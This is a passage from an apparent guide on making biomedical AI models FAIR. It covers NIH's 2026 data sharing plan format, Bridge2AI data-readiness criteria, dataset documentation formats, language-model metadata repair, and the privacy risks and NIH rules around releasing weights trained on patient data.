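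Synapse's *The NIH Just Released the Draft 2023-2028 Strategic Plan for Data Science* (2025) criticised the draft for not addressing the open sharing of AI models. NIH's (2025) summary of the final plan, written for researchers, highlights consent, software tools, training and ways to connect datasets, but does not mention sharing models. ExecutiveGov reported in 2025 that NIH also intended to write a separate AI strategy to make models more transparent.

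### The 2026 change to sharing plans

On 25 February 2026, NIH (2026) announced a much shorter data management and sharing plan for applications due on or after 25 May. Its institutes had evaluated over 1,100 plans since 2023. Most were acceptable as submitted or after minor revisions, but many contained unnecessary detail and exceeded the recommended length.

The new plan has seven elements, five of which need only a yes or no. In the other two, applicants have up to 300 words to explain any limits on sharing, and up to 100 words to list the types of data they expect and a repository for each. Becker Medical Library's *Updated Resources for 2026 NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan Format* (2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, notes that the final form also allows "not applicable". NIH calls the form a pilot, but told the library that applicants must use it unless a funding call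 specifies otherwise. The form omits elements that individual institutes had added, such as the mental health institute's schedule for validating data.

The earlier guidance had recommended a narrative. University of Missouri–St. Louis' *NIH Data Sharing Policy* reproduces some of its wording. Applicants described the metadata and documentation that would accompany the data, named any special tools needed to work with the data, and indicated which standards they would apply. In 2025 a Becker Medical Library post advised teams with machine learning projects to use these elements for three resources:

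- Croissant, a metadata format for machine learning datasets, under documentation.
- FAIR4ML, the metadata schema for models, also under documentation.
- DOME, a checklist for reporting machine learning studies in biology, under standards.

NIH has removed all three narrative elements. It states that the new notice supersedes the old guidance and that plans should include "only" the seven elements, none of which concerns metadata, software or standards. A team may still use Croissant, FAIR4ML and DOME, but the plan has no obvious place to commit to using them.

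The loss is smaller for models than it may seem, because the old guidance did not cover them either. Its software element was about the tools other people would need to use the shared data. The library had found a sensible way to fit models into a form designed for data. Still, an approved plan is a term of the award, so a team that named FAIR4ML in its plan had committed to using it.

NIH's *2026 Pilot Data Management and Sharing Plan Format Available* (2026) emphasises that the 2023 policy has not changed. Under that policy, a plan describes how researchers will manage and share data and the accompanying metadata, which is defined to include provenance and data transformations. But the new form has no question about metadata, including provenance and data transformations.

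NIH made the change to reduce the burden on applicants, clear up common confusion and make compliance easier to monitor. The last reason is a good one, because a programme officer can check a "yes" and a repository name much faster than two pages of prose. According to Becker Medical Library, NIH also asks in annual progress reports whether the project has generated and shared data, where, and under which persistent identifier. This amounts to a yearly check on principle F1. The questions do not cover whether the files have units, standard codes or a history of cleaning, so a laboratory could report poorly described data as shared.

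Librarians who advise researchers have noticed the risk. MIT Libraries' *Changes Coming to NIH Data Management and Sharing Plans* warns that the format "does not encourage planning and budgeting for all the data management activities" that the policy requires. Ohio State University Health Sciences Library adds that researchers must still work through many complex issues to answer the simple questions accurately. These are predictions by people with experience of such plans. The form is too new for anyone to have compared the resulting datasets, and long plans did not guarantee good documentation either.

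On 29 July 2026 NIH extended the format to older projects. The *Implementation Update* (2026) tells anyone who applied before 25 May and is still waiting for an award to submit a revised plan at the "Just-in-Time" stage, shortly before the award. Holders of active awards must switch in an annual progress report, even if they applied before the 2023 policy took effect. Grantees no longer need approval before they change a plan. Since 1 October 2026 they have reported changes, such as a different repository or timetable, in the progress report. The update may affect promises that teams have already made. A team that named FAIR4ML in its 2024 plan, for example, now has to rewrite it in a format with no question about metadata.

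### The second stage of Bridge2AI

NIH plans to fund work on models in the second stage of Bridge2AI. *Bridge2AI Network for AI Health Science* (2026), a forecast dated 8 July, describes a network of three to five centres with expected funding of $7 million. The centres would evaluate models from Bridge2AI and elsewhere, and develop frameworks for judging whether AI models and methods are reproducible, replicable and transparent. They would also produce training, best practices for building trustworthy models, and principles for laboratories run by AI agents.

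NIH expects to publish the call on 1 January 2027, with applications due on 1 March and awards in August. These dates can change, but NIH had not revised the forecast by early December 2026. The centres' frameworks could fill the gap in documentation standards that the 2024 workshop identified. But the forecast does not require other grantees to follow them, and the first awards would come nearly eight years after the advisory group recommended model cards.

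### European funders

The European Union makes FAIR a contractual duty for grantees of Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. Under the model grant agreement, they must manage the digital data they generate in line with the FAIR principles, keep a data management plan up to date and deposit the data in a trusted repository. They may restrict access for legitimate reasons, but they must describe the data in machine-readable metadata that include the licence and persistent identifiers. They must also use the repository to give information about any other outputs or tools needed to reuse or validate the data.

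The European Commission's template for the data management plan lists models, software, workflows and protocols among the "other research outputs" that grantees should consider, and encourages grantees to manage them in line with FAIR. This is weaker than the requirement for data, and "models" can mean any kind of scientific model. But a Horizon Europe team that follows the template still has to think about its model when it plans the project.

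The German Research Foundation requires applicants to explain how they will handle research data. Its checklist covers documentation, storage, legal conditions and long-term access, and includes a question about the software needed to use the data. The checklist has no separate heading for models.

Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, has had a wider policy since 2017, covering data, software and research materials. It asks applicants for an outputs management plan if they expect to produce significant outputs of these kinds. The readmission model's scripts are clearly software, so Wellcome's policy covers more of the project than NIH's does, although it has no separate category for trained models.

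### What the readmission team promises NIH

Suppose the readmission team applies for an NIH grant before starting work, and the hospitals will allow controlled access to the data, meaning release only to approved users who accept conditions. This table paraphrases the seven elements and gives plausible answers.

| Element | What NIH asks | The team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will you share the data behind your findings to the maximum appropriate extent? | Yes |
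| 2 | Will you share them by the time of publication, or by the end of the award if the findings are unpublished? | Yes |
| 3 | Will they stay available for as long as repository and journal policies require? | Yes |
| 4 | What will limit sharing, and why? (300 words) | The data describe individual patients, and the hospitals' agreements permit release only to approved users |
| 5 | Will you protect participants' privacy, rights and confidentiality? | Yes, with access controls |
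| 6 | What types of data do you expect, and which repository might hold each? (100 words) | Human health-record data with readmission labels, and predicted risks for the test admissions, both in a controlled-access repository |
| 7 | Will you meet the rules for large-scale human genomic data? | Not applicable |

Element 2 has the most immediate consequences, because the team has to finish preparing the admissions data before its paper comes out. For Element 6, Becker Medical Library recommends listing together the datasets that the team will deposit together, instead of listing them by experiment. Each entry then corresponds to one repository and one identifier in the progress reports.

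The team could also list the model's weights under Element 6. NIH asks for scientific data there, so a programme officer might object, but if NIH accepted the entry, the team would have committed in writing to releasing the weights. Without that entry, the team could keep every promise in the table and still publish the model with hardly any documentation.

### What belongs in an internal plan

The team therefore needs a second, internal plan that covers what NIH does not ask about. It can be short, but each entry should name the person responsible.

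| Subject | What the team decides before it starts |
|---|---|
| Rights | What each of the three hospitals will let the team release, including the weights, and under what licence |
| Data documentation | Who writes the data dictionary, and where the team logs each cleaning step |
| Metadata | Croissant for the dataset and FAIR4ML for the model |
| Study report | TRIPOD+AI and DOME, with notes for each item during the work |
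| Release | Where the weights and code will go, and how the team will number versions |
| Testing | A commitment to report the AUROC at the third hospital, whatever it is |
| After the grant | Who answers questions, who may withdraw the model, and who keeps its record available |
| Budget | Staff time and fees for all of the above |

Rights to share the data and model come first because problems with them are the hardest to fix later. If the hospital agreements cover only the admissions data, the team may finish the model and find that nobody has the authority to release its weights. It is also easier to commit to testing the model and reporting the results early on, before a poor result gives anyone a reason to leave it out.

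The log of cleaning steps is easier to keep during the work than to reconstruct afterwards. If a programmer fills in missing blood pressures with the average without recording it and leaves the project a year later, the rest of the team may be unable to tell which values are real. Writing the data dictionary also helps the team, because the two hospitals have to agree on what counts as a readmission before anyone creates the labels.

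Applicants need to work out data management costs before the award. NIH assesses sharing plans at the Just-in-Time stage, and Becker Medical Library reports that in June 2026 an NIH official said the agency was seriously considering having applicants submit the plans at that stage too. But NIH reviews the budget earlier, and applicants must base their request for data management money on a plan. The library lists data preparation, documentation, repository fees, storage and staff time as common costs.

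NIH allows grantees to use award money for long-term preservation, but they must spend it before the award ends. The readmission team should therefore request enough to pay the repository's fees in advance. NIH's rules on these costs refer to data, so they may not cover the model card or the model's metadata. It would be safer to include that work in the staff time for developing the model, and to check with NIH staff before applying.

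## Preparing and describing the training data

The readmission team's internal plan assigns someone to write the data dictionary and someone to log each cleaning step, starting when the hospitals hand over their records. The data must be FAIR at this stage because the team can't train a model on records it can't find, open or lawfully use. But a model can still learn the wrong thing from a dataset that has a DOI, a licence and a standard file format.

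*Bridge2AI recommendations for AI-ready genomic data* (Cannon, Goar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from autism research in which a model trained on genome sequences produced preliminary findings that reflected whether a sample came from saliva or blood more than any real biological association. Key metadata about the samples were missing. R1 calls for relevant attributes but is too general to specify that sample source is one of them. The paper therefore lists the fields that DNA sequencing data need and ranks each as must, should or may, with specimen type ranked as a must. If a field does not apply to a study, the provider writes "not applicable" or "not collected", because a blank cell could mean either.

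### Bridge2AI's seven criteria

Researchers in Bridge2AI, the NIH programme for new biomedical datasets, wrote *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data*, which adds six criteria to FAIRness, with 28 recommended practices in all. The programme's four flagship datasets show how different teams have tried to meet these criteria. The sizes in the table come from *CHORUS Dataset Documentation* (Bridge2AI), *Standards in the Preparation of Biomedical Research Metadata* (Caufield, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), *Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) and *Version 3 of the AI-READI Dataset is Released* (FAIR Data Innovations Hub, 2025).

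| Dataset | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CHoRUS | Hospital records, monitor signals and images of acutely ill patients | 23,400 admissions from 14 hospitals (November 2024) |
| CM4AI | Maps of the internal architecture of human cells | Experiments on 200 proteins |
| Bridge2AI-Voice | Measurements from voice recordings, with diagnoses and questionnaires | 48,226 recordings from 1,370 participants (2026) |
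| AI-READI | Eye images, heart traces, glucose readings and other data on type 2 diabetes | 2,280 participants (December 2025) |

The FAIRness practices largely restate FAIR principles F4, A2, I1 and R1.1, but allow a data use agreement in place of a licence. AI-READI gives each version of its dataset its own DOI. The University of Virginia Dataverse lists separate DOIs for CM4AI's March and June 2025 releases, so a team can state exactly which release it trained on.

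Provenance records must trace each processed file back to its source and name the people responsible. CM4AI has made the most progress, with graphs that link data files to specific experiments, samples and archived software versions. Caufield and colleagues reviewed the four projects between July 2024 and January 2025 and found that CHoRUS was still investigating how best to use the same tools.

Characterization has the most practices: a searchable description, statistics, a machine-readable data dictionary, known sources of bias and quality checks. CHoRUS runs scripts that produce thousands of results on whether values are complete, plausible and in the right format. The voice release includes a web page that shows how often each clinical or questionnaire field is blank and how its values are distributed.

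The "pre-model explainability" criterion requires the provider to write a datasheet, identify suitable and unsuitable uses, and supply a way to verify the files, such as a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file changes). The name is confusing because the criterion doesn't concern a model's predictions. AI-READI wrote a Healthsheet, a version of the datasheet for health data. Caufield and colleagues call writing it "a laborious task".

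To meet the ethics criteria, the provider documents how it obtained the data, how it protected privacy and who may use the data. *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data* advises against CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up rights, because it places no enforceable conditions on later users. AI-READI's users must agree to use the data only for research related to type 2 diabetes. The voice project releases measurements instead of raw audio, and researchers need their institution's approval to get the audio. The four projects also gathered public input and set their download rules in different ways, according to Vanderbilt University's *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence machine learning applications* (2025).

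Sustainability requires a lasting repository, a copy of the unprocessed data and a governance plan. CM4AI sends the raw reads from one kind of gene experiment to NIH's Sequence Read Archive. It puts the processed files in Figshare, because no specialised repository exists for them, and links them to the raw reads in its provenance graphs.

Computability means that programs can open and check the data, and that users know about any division into training and test sets. AI-READI's third version takes up 3.8 terabytes, so the project also offers a 180-gigabyte version with 100 participants to let researchers test their code before downloading everything. The project also supplies example notebooks and a program that loads the data for training.

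Bridge2AI scores each practice as present or absent and reports a percentage for each criterion, with no overall pass mark. The scores show where practices are missing, but a careless datasheet can earn the same credit as a careful one. The programme also evaluated its own datasets, so the results are not an independent test of the criteria.

### Four ways to document a dataset

A datasheet is a set of prose answers to questions about a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format, and Bridge2AI's version keeps their main questions: why the creators made the dataset, what each entry represents, how they acquired the data, what other tasks it could serve, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Prose answers can include reasons and warnings. The CHoRUS datasheet, for example, includes a note that identifying details were still being removed from images in November 2024.

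A data dictionary describes individual columns. Every data file in the voice release has one. For a questionnaire, the dictionary gives each question as worded on the form, the type of value and the permitted answers.

Croissant, which the readmission team plans to use for its dataset, comes from MLCommons, an engineering consortium for AI. Version 1.0 of the specification, from 2024, has four layers:

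- **Metadata:** the dataset's name, description, creators and licence.
- **Resources:** the files, where they are and codes for checking them.
- **Structure:** how the contents form records, including the type of each column and how tables join.
- **Semantics:** what the data mean to a machine learning program, such as which column is the label and which records are for testing.

Each Croissant file also identifies the version of the specification it follows, so software can apply the right rules. Caufield and colleagues value Croissant because common training tools such as TensorFlow can use it directly. The CM4AI and voice teams are working to generate Croissant files automatically from their existing metadata. The Croissant RAI extension adds fields for bias and appropriate use.

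RO-Crate packages files together with a machine-readable description of each file and how it relates to the others. *FAIRSCAPE* (Al Manir, Levinson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that builds such packages for Bridge2AI. For every computation, a researcher records the input, the software used and the output. The FAIRSCAPE software links these into a graph, checks tables against their data dictionaries and generates a datasheet from the metadata. If the readmission team later found a mistake in a cleaning script, they could use such a graph to find every file the script had produced.

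| Document | What it expresses best | What a user still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Reasons, known biases and unsuitable uses | Anything a program can reliably act on, if the datasheet is only prose |
| Data dictionary | The meaning, unit and permitted values of each column | Why some patients are absent |
| Croissant | How to load the files, find the labels and keep the test set separate | A full account of the computations behind the files |
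| RO-Crate with provenance | Which input and software version produced each file | Whether the cleaning decisions were sensible |

The formats overlap, since Croissant can hold column descriptions and an RO-Crate can contain all the other documents. A small team could start with the data dictionary, because they need to know what the columns mean to write the other documents.

### How descriptions fail

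Missing units can harm a model without causing an error message. Caufield and colleagues give the example of blood pressure, which some systems store in millimetres of mercury and others in kilopascals. A normal reading of 120 in the first unit is 16 in the second. If the column has no unit, a model may treat normal readings from a hospital that uses kilopascals as extremely low.

Free text causes a different problem. Sundaram, Gonçalves and Musen (2025), in *Toward Total Recall*, show a record from BioSample, a US archive of sample descriptions, in which the entry under "tissue" is "lung cancer". That is a disease, so a search for lung tissue can miss the sample. In PubChem, a public chemistry database, an earlier project found 299 names for what 20 standard terms could express, as van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve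 Data Readiness?*

A shared data format only partly solves these problems. The CRITICAL dataset combines records of 371,365 patients from four US sites in OMOP, a common structure for health records that CHoRUS also uses. In *The CRITICAL Records Integrated Standardization Pipeline (CRISP)*, Luo and Li (2026) found that cleaning the data and reconciling vocabularies still required significant work.

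Researchers using a dataset cannot see exclusions and substitutions unless someone writes them down. The release notes of the HBCD Study (2025), which follows children's development, are a good example of such a record. They show that the team changed the recorded sex to "Other" for participants with only a first visit, about 760 of 1,426 participants by the counts in the notes. A researcher without the notes would take "Other" for a real answer. The team also replaced both missing values and some extreme ones with "n/a", so researchers cannot tell them apart from the file alone.

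Even a flagship dataset's datasheet can have gaps. Bridge2AI's *Flagship Dataset of Type 2 Diabetes from the AI-READI Project* (2024) covers an earlier version with 1,067 participants, but its counts by diabetes status add up to 1,065. The two missing people belong to the test set, and the field for missing information is blank. The datasheet also reports 80 men and 80 women in the test set, but the project removed sex from the dataset, so users need to get that information elsewhere to check whether a model works worse for women.

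Dataset creators in machine learning generally write least about limitations. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML* examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Only 2.1% of the text for the top 100 covered what to consider before using the data.

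The most serious omission for the readmission model would be patient identity. Suppose a patient has three admissions, and the team assigns admissions to the training and test sets at random. Two may end up in the training set and one in the test set. The patient's age, kidney function and other diagnoses hardly change between admissions, so the model can score well by recognising the patient. The AUROC then overstates performance on new patients, and readers can't detect this from the AUROC alone. Repeated visits are common in biomedical data. HBCD's 1,426 participants, for example, had 2,207 visits. Bensoussan and colleagues number the voice sessions within each participant, which lets users keep all of one person's recordings in the same set.

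### Repairing metadata with language models

Old repositories contain far too many poor records for people to correct by hand. Sundaram and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could correct them, using 4,800 records on lung, liver and ovarian cancer, half from BioSample and half from GEO, an archive of gene activity data. GPT-4 rewrote each record twice, once with BioSample's data dictionary in the prompt and once with a template from CEDAR, a tool for building metadata forms. The template specifies the permitted fields and the vocabulary for each value. For instance, the value for "tissue" must come from an anatomy vocabulary.

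The team then searched for four tissues and measured recall, the share of relevant records that a search finds.

| Archive | Original records | With data dictionary | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioSample | 20% | 44% | 82% |
| GEO | 15% | 32% | 44% |
| Average | 18% | 38% | 63% |

Precision, the share of retrieved records that are relevant, rose from 58% to 66% with the template. About a third of the results were still wrong by the study's standard, but that standard was rough because the researchers assigned the "correct" tissue with simple word rules, which sometimes counted GPT-4's right answers as wrong. The search also required exact matches, so a search engine that recognises synonyms would have had a higher baseline.

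GPT-4 did make some real errors, occasionally changing a correct "blood" to "lung" in long records, probably because "lung" appeared elsewhere. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a lung cancer sample can still come from blood or from a tumour that has spread to another organ, so "lung" may be a guess. Sundaram and colleagues recommend manual review and built a tool that displays the original and corrected records side by side.

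Van Weesep and colleagues studied bioassays, laboratory tests of what a substance does to a biological system. Of nearly two million assays in PubChem, 36% had no recorded format, which indicates whether the test used purified molecules, cells or whole organisms. The researchers used seven language models to assign formats from a standard vocabulary, based on the assays' descriptions. On 1,097 assays with labels from ChEMBL, a curated database, the models' majority vote matched the label 96% of the time. The vote identified 87% of the assays that ChEMBL labelled as organism-based, and 77% of the assays it classified as organism-based had that label in ChEMBL.

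These figures measure agreement with existing labels rather than accuracy, because those labels also contain errors. ChEMBL and BARD, a smaller source with more expert checking, disagreed on 24 of the 236 assays that both had labelled. On another set of PubChem assays, the majority vote matched BARD's labels 86% of the time but third-party labels only 65% of the time.

A senior curator reviewed 17 disputed assays and agreed with the models' answers immediately on six and after reading their evidence on six more. The curator found four other answers plausible and rejected one. In the rejected case, several models correctly described the malaria parasite as a single-celled organism but still labelled the test "cell-based". The results are encouraging, but they reflect one person's judgement of a few selected cases, and a well-written argument from a model may persuade a curator even when it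 is wrong.

Models cost $3 to $9 per 1,000 records, which is cheap enough to check whole archives. Van Weesep and colleagues propose accepting a label when the model is confident and the label agrees with BARD, and sending the rest to curators. Curators also have to settle ambiguous definitions and check that the evidence supports the label. Neither people nor models can recover a fact that nobody recorded, such as why a hospital left certain patients out of a file.

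### The dataset record for the readmission model

The readmission team can avoid most of this repair work by writing its record as it prepares the data. It should keep both the unaltered extract and the cleaned table. NIDDK Central Repository's *AI Readiness and Preparing AI Ready Datasets* (2023) similarly required entrants in a data challenge to submit both a "raw" and an "AI-ready" dataset.

The record begins with the exclusions. All numbers in these two tables are invented.

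| Step, in order | Admissions removed | Admissions left |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure admissions in the two hospitals' extracts | | 55,240 |
| Duplicate records | 640 | 54,600 |
| Patient under 18 | 110 | 54,490 |
| Patient died in hospital | 2,390 | 52,100 |
| Transfer to another acute hospital | 1,700 | 50,400 |
| Less than 30 days of follow-up | 1,150 | 49,250 |
| No identifier to link a patient's admissions | 1,250 | 48,000 |

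The order matters because one admission can meet several conditions, and the team counts it only under the first one it meets. The last step deserves a comment in the datasheet because, if most of those 1,250 admissions involve people without a fixed address, the model has had few examples of them to learn from.

| Field | Entry | Main place for it |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | One row per admission: 48,000 admissions of 36,500 patients, discharged from 2017 to 2022 | Datasheet |
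| Label | 1 for an unplanned admission to either hospital, for any cause, within 30 days of discharge; otherwise 0 | Data dictionary |
| Known label errors | Readmissions to other hospitals count as 0 | Datasheet |
| Split | At random by patient: 29,200 patients (38,400 admissions) for training, 7,300 patients (9,600 admissions) for testing | Croissant |
| Units | Systolic blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, with the second hospital's values converted from kilopascals | Data dictionary |
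| Missing values | Systolic pressure missing in 1,920 admissions; filled with the training median and marked in a separate column | Data dictionary |
| Unsuitable uses | Patients under 18, and patients without heart failure | Datasheet |
| Processing | Version and hash of each file, linked to the script that produced it | RO-Crate |

The team calculates the median used to fill in missing values from the training admissions alone, so that the test set does not influence the training data. It also has to match patients between the two hospitals before splitting the data, because a person treated at both has two patient numbers and could otherwise end up in both the training and test sets. The same check should cover the 6,000 admissions from the third hospital. If some of those patients were also in the training data, the AUROC of 0.71 would be a less reliable measure of how the model performs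 on new patients.

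## Deciding what to share when the model was trained on patients' data

The readmission team can publish its description of the 48,000 admissions, but not the records themselves. Deciding whether to publish the model's weights is harder. They contain no names or addresses, but the team derived them from patients' records and can't tell by inspecting them how much they retain about any one person.

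A model can be FAIR even if only approved users can download it or its owners have deleted it, provided that a public record describes it and states the conditions of access. Principle A1.2 allows access checks, and A2 requires metadata to remain available after the data are gone. The US repository dbGaP already works this way for data from human genetic studies. NCBI's *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026) describes public pages that summarise each study's design, files and access rules, so researchers can judge whether the data would help them before they apply for access.

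### How weights can reveal training data

Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit the examples. A model with enough capacity can memorise, fitting the peculiarities of individual patients as well as general patterns. Memorisation is easiest to see in a decision tree. If the tree keeps splitting until a branch contains one patient, the value at the end of that branch is that patient's outcome, and anyone with the weights can read it.

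Attackers can exploit memorisation in two main ways. In extraction, they get the model to reproduce its training data. This is mostly a risk with generative models, because they output text, images or DNA sequences. In membership inference, attackers already have a person's data and want to know whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so a common attack trains dozens of similar models, some with the person's data and some without, and checks which group the target model's error on that data most resembles.

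Researchers disagree about how much membership matters. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that an attacker can infer a further sensitive fact about someone with certainty only if the training data cover a whole population, in which case membership is not secret. The argument is weaker for a dataset defined by a disease. Everyone in the readmission data was in hospital with heart failure, so membership reveals a diagnosis. But the attacker would need the patient's blood pressure, kidney function and other inputs to test for membership, and someone who has all of those probably already knows about the heart failure.

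### Measurements on tree models and health records

The closest evidence for the readmission model comes from *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025). Preen and Smith attacked decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models (a common type of gradient-boosted trees) trained on six datasets, one of which described 1,177 heart failure patients in intensive care. They assumed a well-informed attacker to estimate the worst case.

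Of about 73,600 combinations of dataset, algorithm and settings, only 451 let the attack identify training-set members significantly better than chance while keeping false alarms rare. But when Preen and Smith compared the records that the attack rated most and least likely to be members, the share of true members almost always differed significantly. The models did leak information, but they rarely leaked enough for an attacker to identify individuals with confidence.

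The advice on settings is more useful to the readmission team than the overall rate. Deep trees, large numbers of trees, and branches that end in very few patients all raised the risk, and the ranking of settings from safe to risky was similar across datasets. Avoiding the risky settings reduced performance only slightly. For single decision trees on the heart failure data, the best AUROC fell by 0.0011. The team can therefore rule out the worst settings before training a model.

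After training, a research team can run structural checks that need little computation, such as counting how many other training patients receive the same output as a given patient. Preen and Smith found that a model that fails these checks is nearly always vulnerable, but that one that passes may be vulnerable too. The team can therefore use the checks to justify withholding a model, but not to show that it is safe to release.

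Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, tested a generative model that continues a patient's hospital history, event by event. They trained it on data from 228,508 patients. A correct continuation may reflect medical knowledge rather than memory of the patient, because many patients with the same disease receive the same drugs. They therefore trained a second version of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history. Nothing in the history predicts the label, so the model can do better than chance only by remembering the patient.

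| Model | AUROC for recovering the label, training patients | AUROC, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 228,508 patients | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The large model memorized a little about its patients as a group, while the small one memorized nearly everything. Stibbe and colleagues also prompted the original large model with the start of a patient's history to see whether it would produce a later diagnosis of depression. It did so in 16.4% of attempts for training patients with that diagnosis and 16.8% for comparable patients outside the training data, so they found no sign of a leak. They caution that their prompts were short and that other attacks might succeed.

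The readmission model's 38,400 training admissions fall between these two sizes, and it is a different kind of model. Neither result transfers directly, so the team has to test its own model. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) released an open-source toolkit for generative health-record models in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, but the methods of Preen and Smith are a better fit for trees.

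### Measurements on genomic models

Leaks from genomic models could do more lasting harm. A person cannot replace a leaked genome, a few hundred variants can identify most people, and relatives who never took part in the study share much of the sequence. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) give these reasons for testing models that generate or analyse DNA. They trained four such models further on small sets of 1,000 sequences, in which they had planted random sequences.

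Evo, by far the largest model tested, recovered every planted sequence in the three datasets from real genomes, even those planted only once. DNABERT-2 recovered between 9% and 17%. In a small model built for the study, the recovery rate rose from about 10% for sequences planted once to at least 88% for those planted 20 times. Repetition might matter for hospital data too, since a patient with many similar admissions appears many times. Membership inference reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79, well above chance but too low to be reliable for any one sequence.

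Hiding the weights does not remove the risk. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to extract training data from Evo 2, a later version of Evo, using only its outputs. They prompted it with 300 or 500 letters from a random point in a sequence, generated up to 30 continuations, and looked for groups of nearly identical ones, on the theory that a model repeats itself when it is reproducing memorized data. Of 888 such groups, 85 contained a stretch of at least 500 letters that matched the training data almost exactly.

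The attack works, but its yield is small because most of these matches have other possible explanations. DNA is full of repeats, and related organisms share long stretches of it. Filtering for complexity and uniqueness left 22 groups. The researchers then removed those that a close relative in the attacker's own collection could explain, which left 11, or four under a stricter rule.

Both genomic studies used sequences from sources such as bacteria, yeast and viruses that infect bacteria, not patients' genomes. The results may differ for human genomes, which are nearly identical from one person to the next.

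### NIH's 2025 rule on generative models

NIH acted before most of these measurements existed. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a notice dated 28 March and numbered NOT-OD-25-081, applies to researchers who use human genomic data from NIH's controlled-access repositories. These "Approved Users" sign an agreement not to pass on the data or anything NIH defines as a data derivative. The notice adds generative AI models, including their parameters, to the derivatives. Until NIH issues further guidance, Approved Users:

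- may continue to develop generative models with the data, if NIH has approved that use;
- may share a model or its parameters only with collaborators who are also Approved Users;
- may not keep the model or its parameters after the project closes;
- may ask NIH to renew an expiring project so that they can go on using the model.

They also may not enter controlled-access data into public generative AI tools. In its news item about the notice (2025), NIH described the rule on sharing such models as a prohibition and left out the exception for approved collaborators.

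The notice covers only generative models and does not mention models that predict disease risk from the same genomes. The general ban on passing on derivatives still applies, so a team with such a predictive model should ask NIH whether it counts as a derivative.

| Principles | Effect of the notice on a generative model |
|---|---|
| F1 to F4 | None: the model can have an identifier and a public, searchable record |
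| A1, A1.1 | The identifier leads everyone to the record, but only approved collaborators to the weights |
| A1.2 | Checks on identity and permission become compulsory |
| A2 | None, and the record is all that remains after the project closes |
| I1 to I3 | None: the record can use standard languages, vocabularies and links |
| R1, R1.2, R1.3 | None on the description, provenance or reporting standard |
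| R1.1 | The team cannot license the weights to the public and has to state the restriction instead |

Most of the fifteen principles can still be met because they concern description. But the practical loss is greater than it appears from the table, since the principles are meant to make models reusable. Once the project closes, even the team that built the model can't rerun it to check a disputed result. Another Approved User could retrain it from the published code, which the notice does not restrict, but retraining may not produce the same weights, as physicists found with their own models.

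NIH called the restriction a pause in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), which asked for advice on the risk of leaks and on techniques that might reduce it. Responses were due by 16 July 2025. As of early December 2026, NIH does not appear to have issued the promised guidance, so a project that closed in the meantime had to delete its model under rules that NIH regards as provisional.

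NIH has applied similar terms to developers, who build and maintain tools and infrastructure with controlled-access data. Under its *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), developers may not distribute data derivatives without approval and must destroy them at the end. The update extends these terms to NIH repositories whose data fall outside the genomic policy. It gives filled-in genetic datasets as an example of a derivative and does not mention models.

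### The draft controlled-access policy

In December 2025, NIH proposed a broader change that may affect the readmission project. A single policy would specify which human data researchers must keep under controlled access (NIH, 2025). It lists eleven types, including genomic data, images of the head and "personal health data", which covers diagnoses, test results and treatment. Researchers could share these data openly if participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and the researchers' institution judged the risk to be very low. Otherwise, they could do so only if a law or international agreement required or authorised it.

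The draft also defines controlled access more strictly than many websites do. A repository would have to review each request in advance, verify who is asking, restrict access from certain countries and meet a security standard. A site that only asks users to register or read non-binding guidance would not qualify.

The readmission team's admissions data and its file of predicted risks and outcomes for individual test patients would clearly be on the list. It is unclear whether the model's weights would be, because the draft does not mention AI models. The draft applies to research that derives data from human data, and weights could count as derived data. But NIH says it may issue guidance on data that typically need no controls, such as summary results, and the weights of a well-regularised model arguably resemble a very detailed summary.

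NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* contains 142 submissions, received by March 2026. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) asked NIH to judge risk by context instead of by type of data alone, and to "explicitly enable reproducible and secure AI development". It also asked NIH to clarify whether data enclaves and federated analysis would satisfy the policy. A data enclave is a secure computer system in which researchers analyse data they cannot take away. In federated analysis, the program runs at each hospital that holds data, and only the results leave.

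AMIA's question matters for models because both methods let outsiders repeat an analysis without receiving patients' records. If NIH does not recognise them, a team may have to either copy data to an approved repository or let no one check its work. An answer would settle only part of the problem, because AMIA did not propose rules for model weights.

Other commenters disagreed about how restrictive the draft should be. The Multicenter Perioperative Outcomes Group, which works with surgical data, called it too restrictive and saw little gain in privacy. The Global BioData Trust wanted more protection, citing membership inference among the risks, and asked who would look after participants' data once a grant ends.

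The proposals are still under consideration, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November 2026. Under the proposals, data shared before a final policy takes effect would need a risk assessment but would not have to be moved behind access controls.

### Forms of release, from open to closed

A team that is allowed to share its model's weights still has to decide how to share them. The options differ mainly in who holds the weights and who can see what users do with them.

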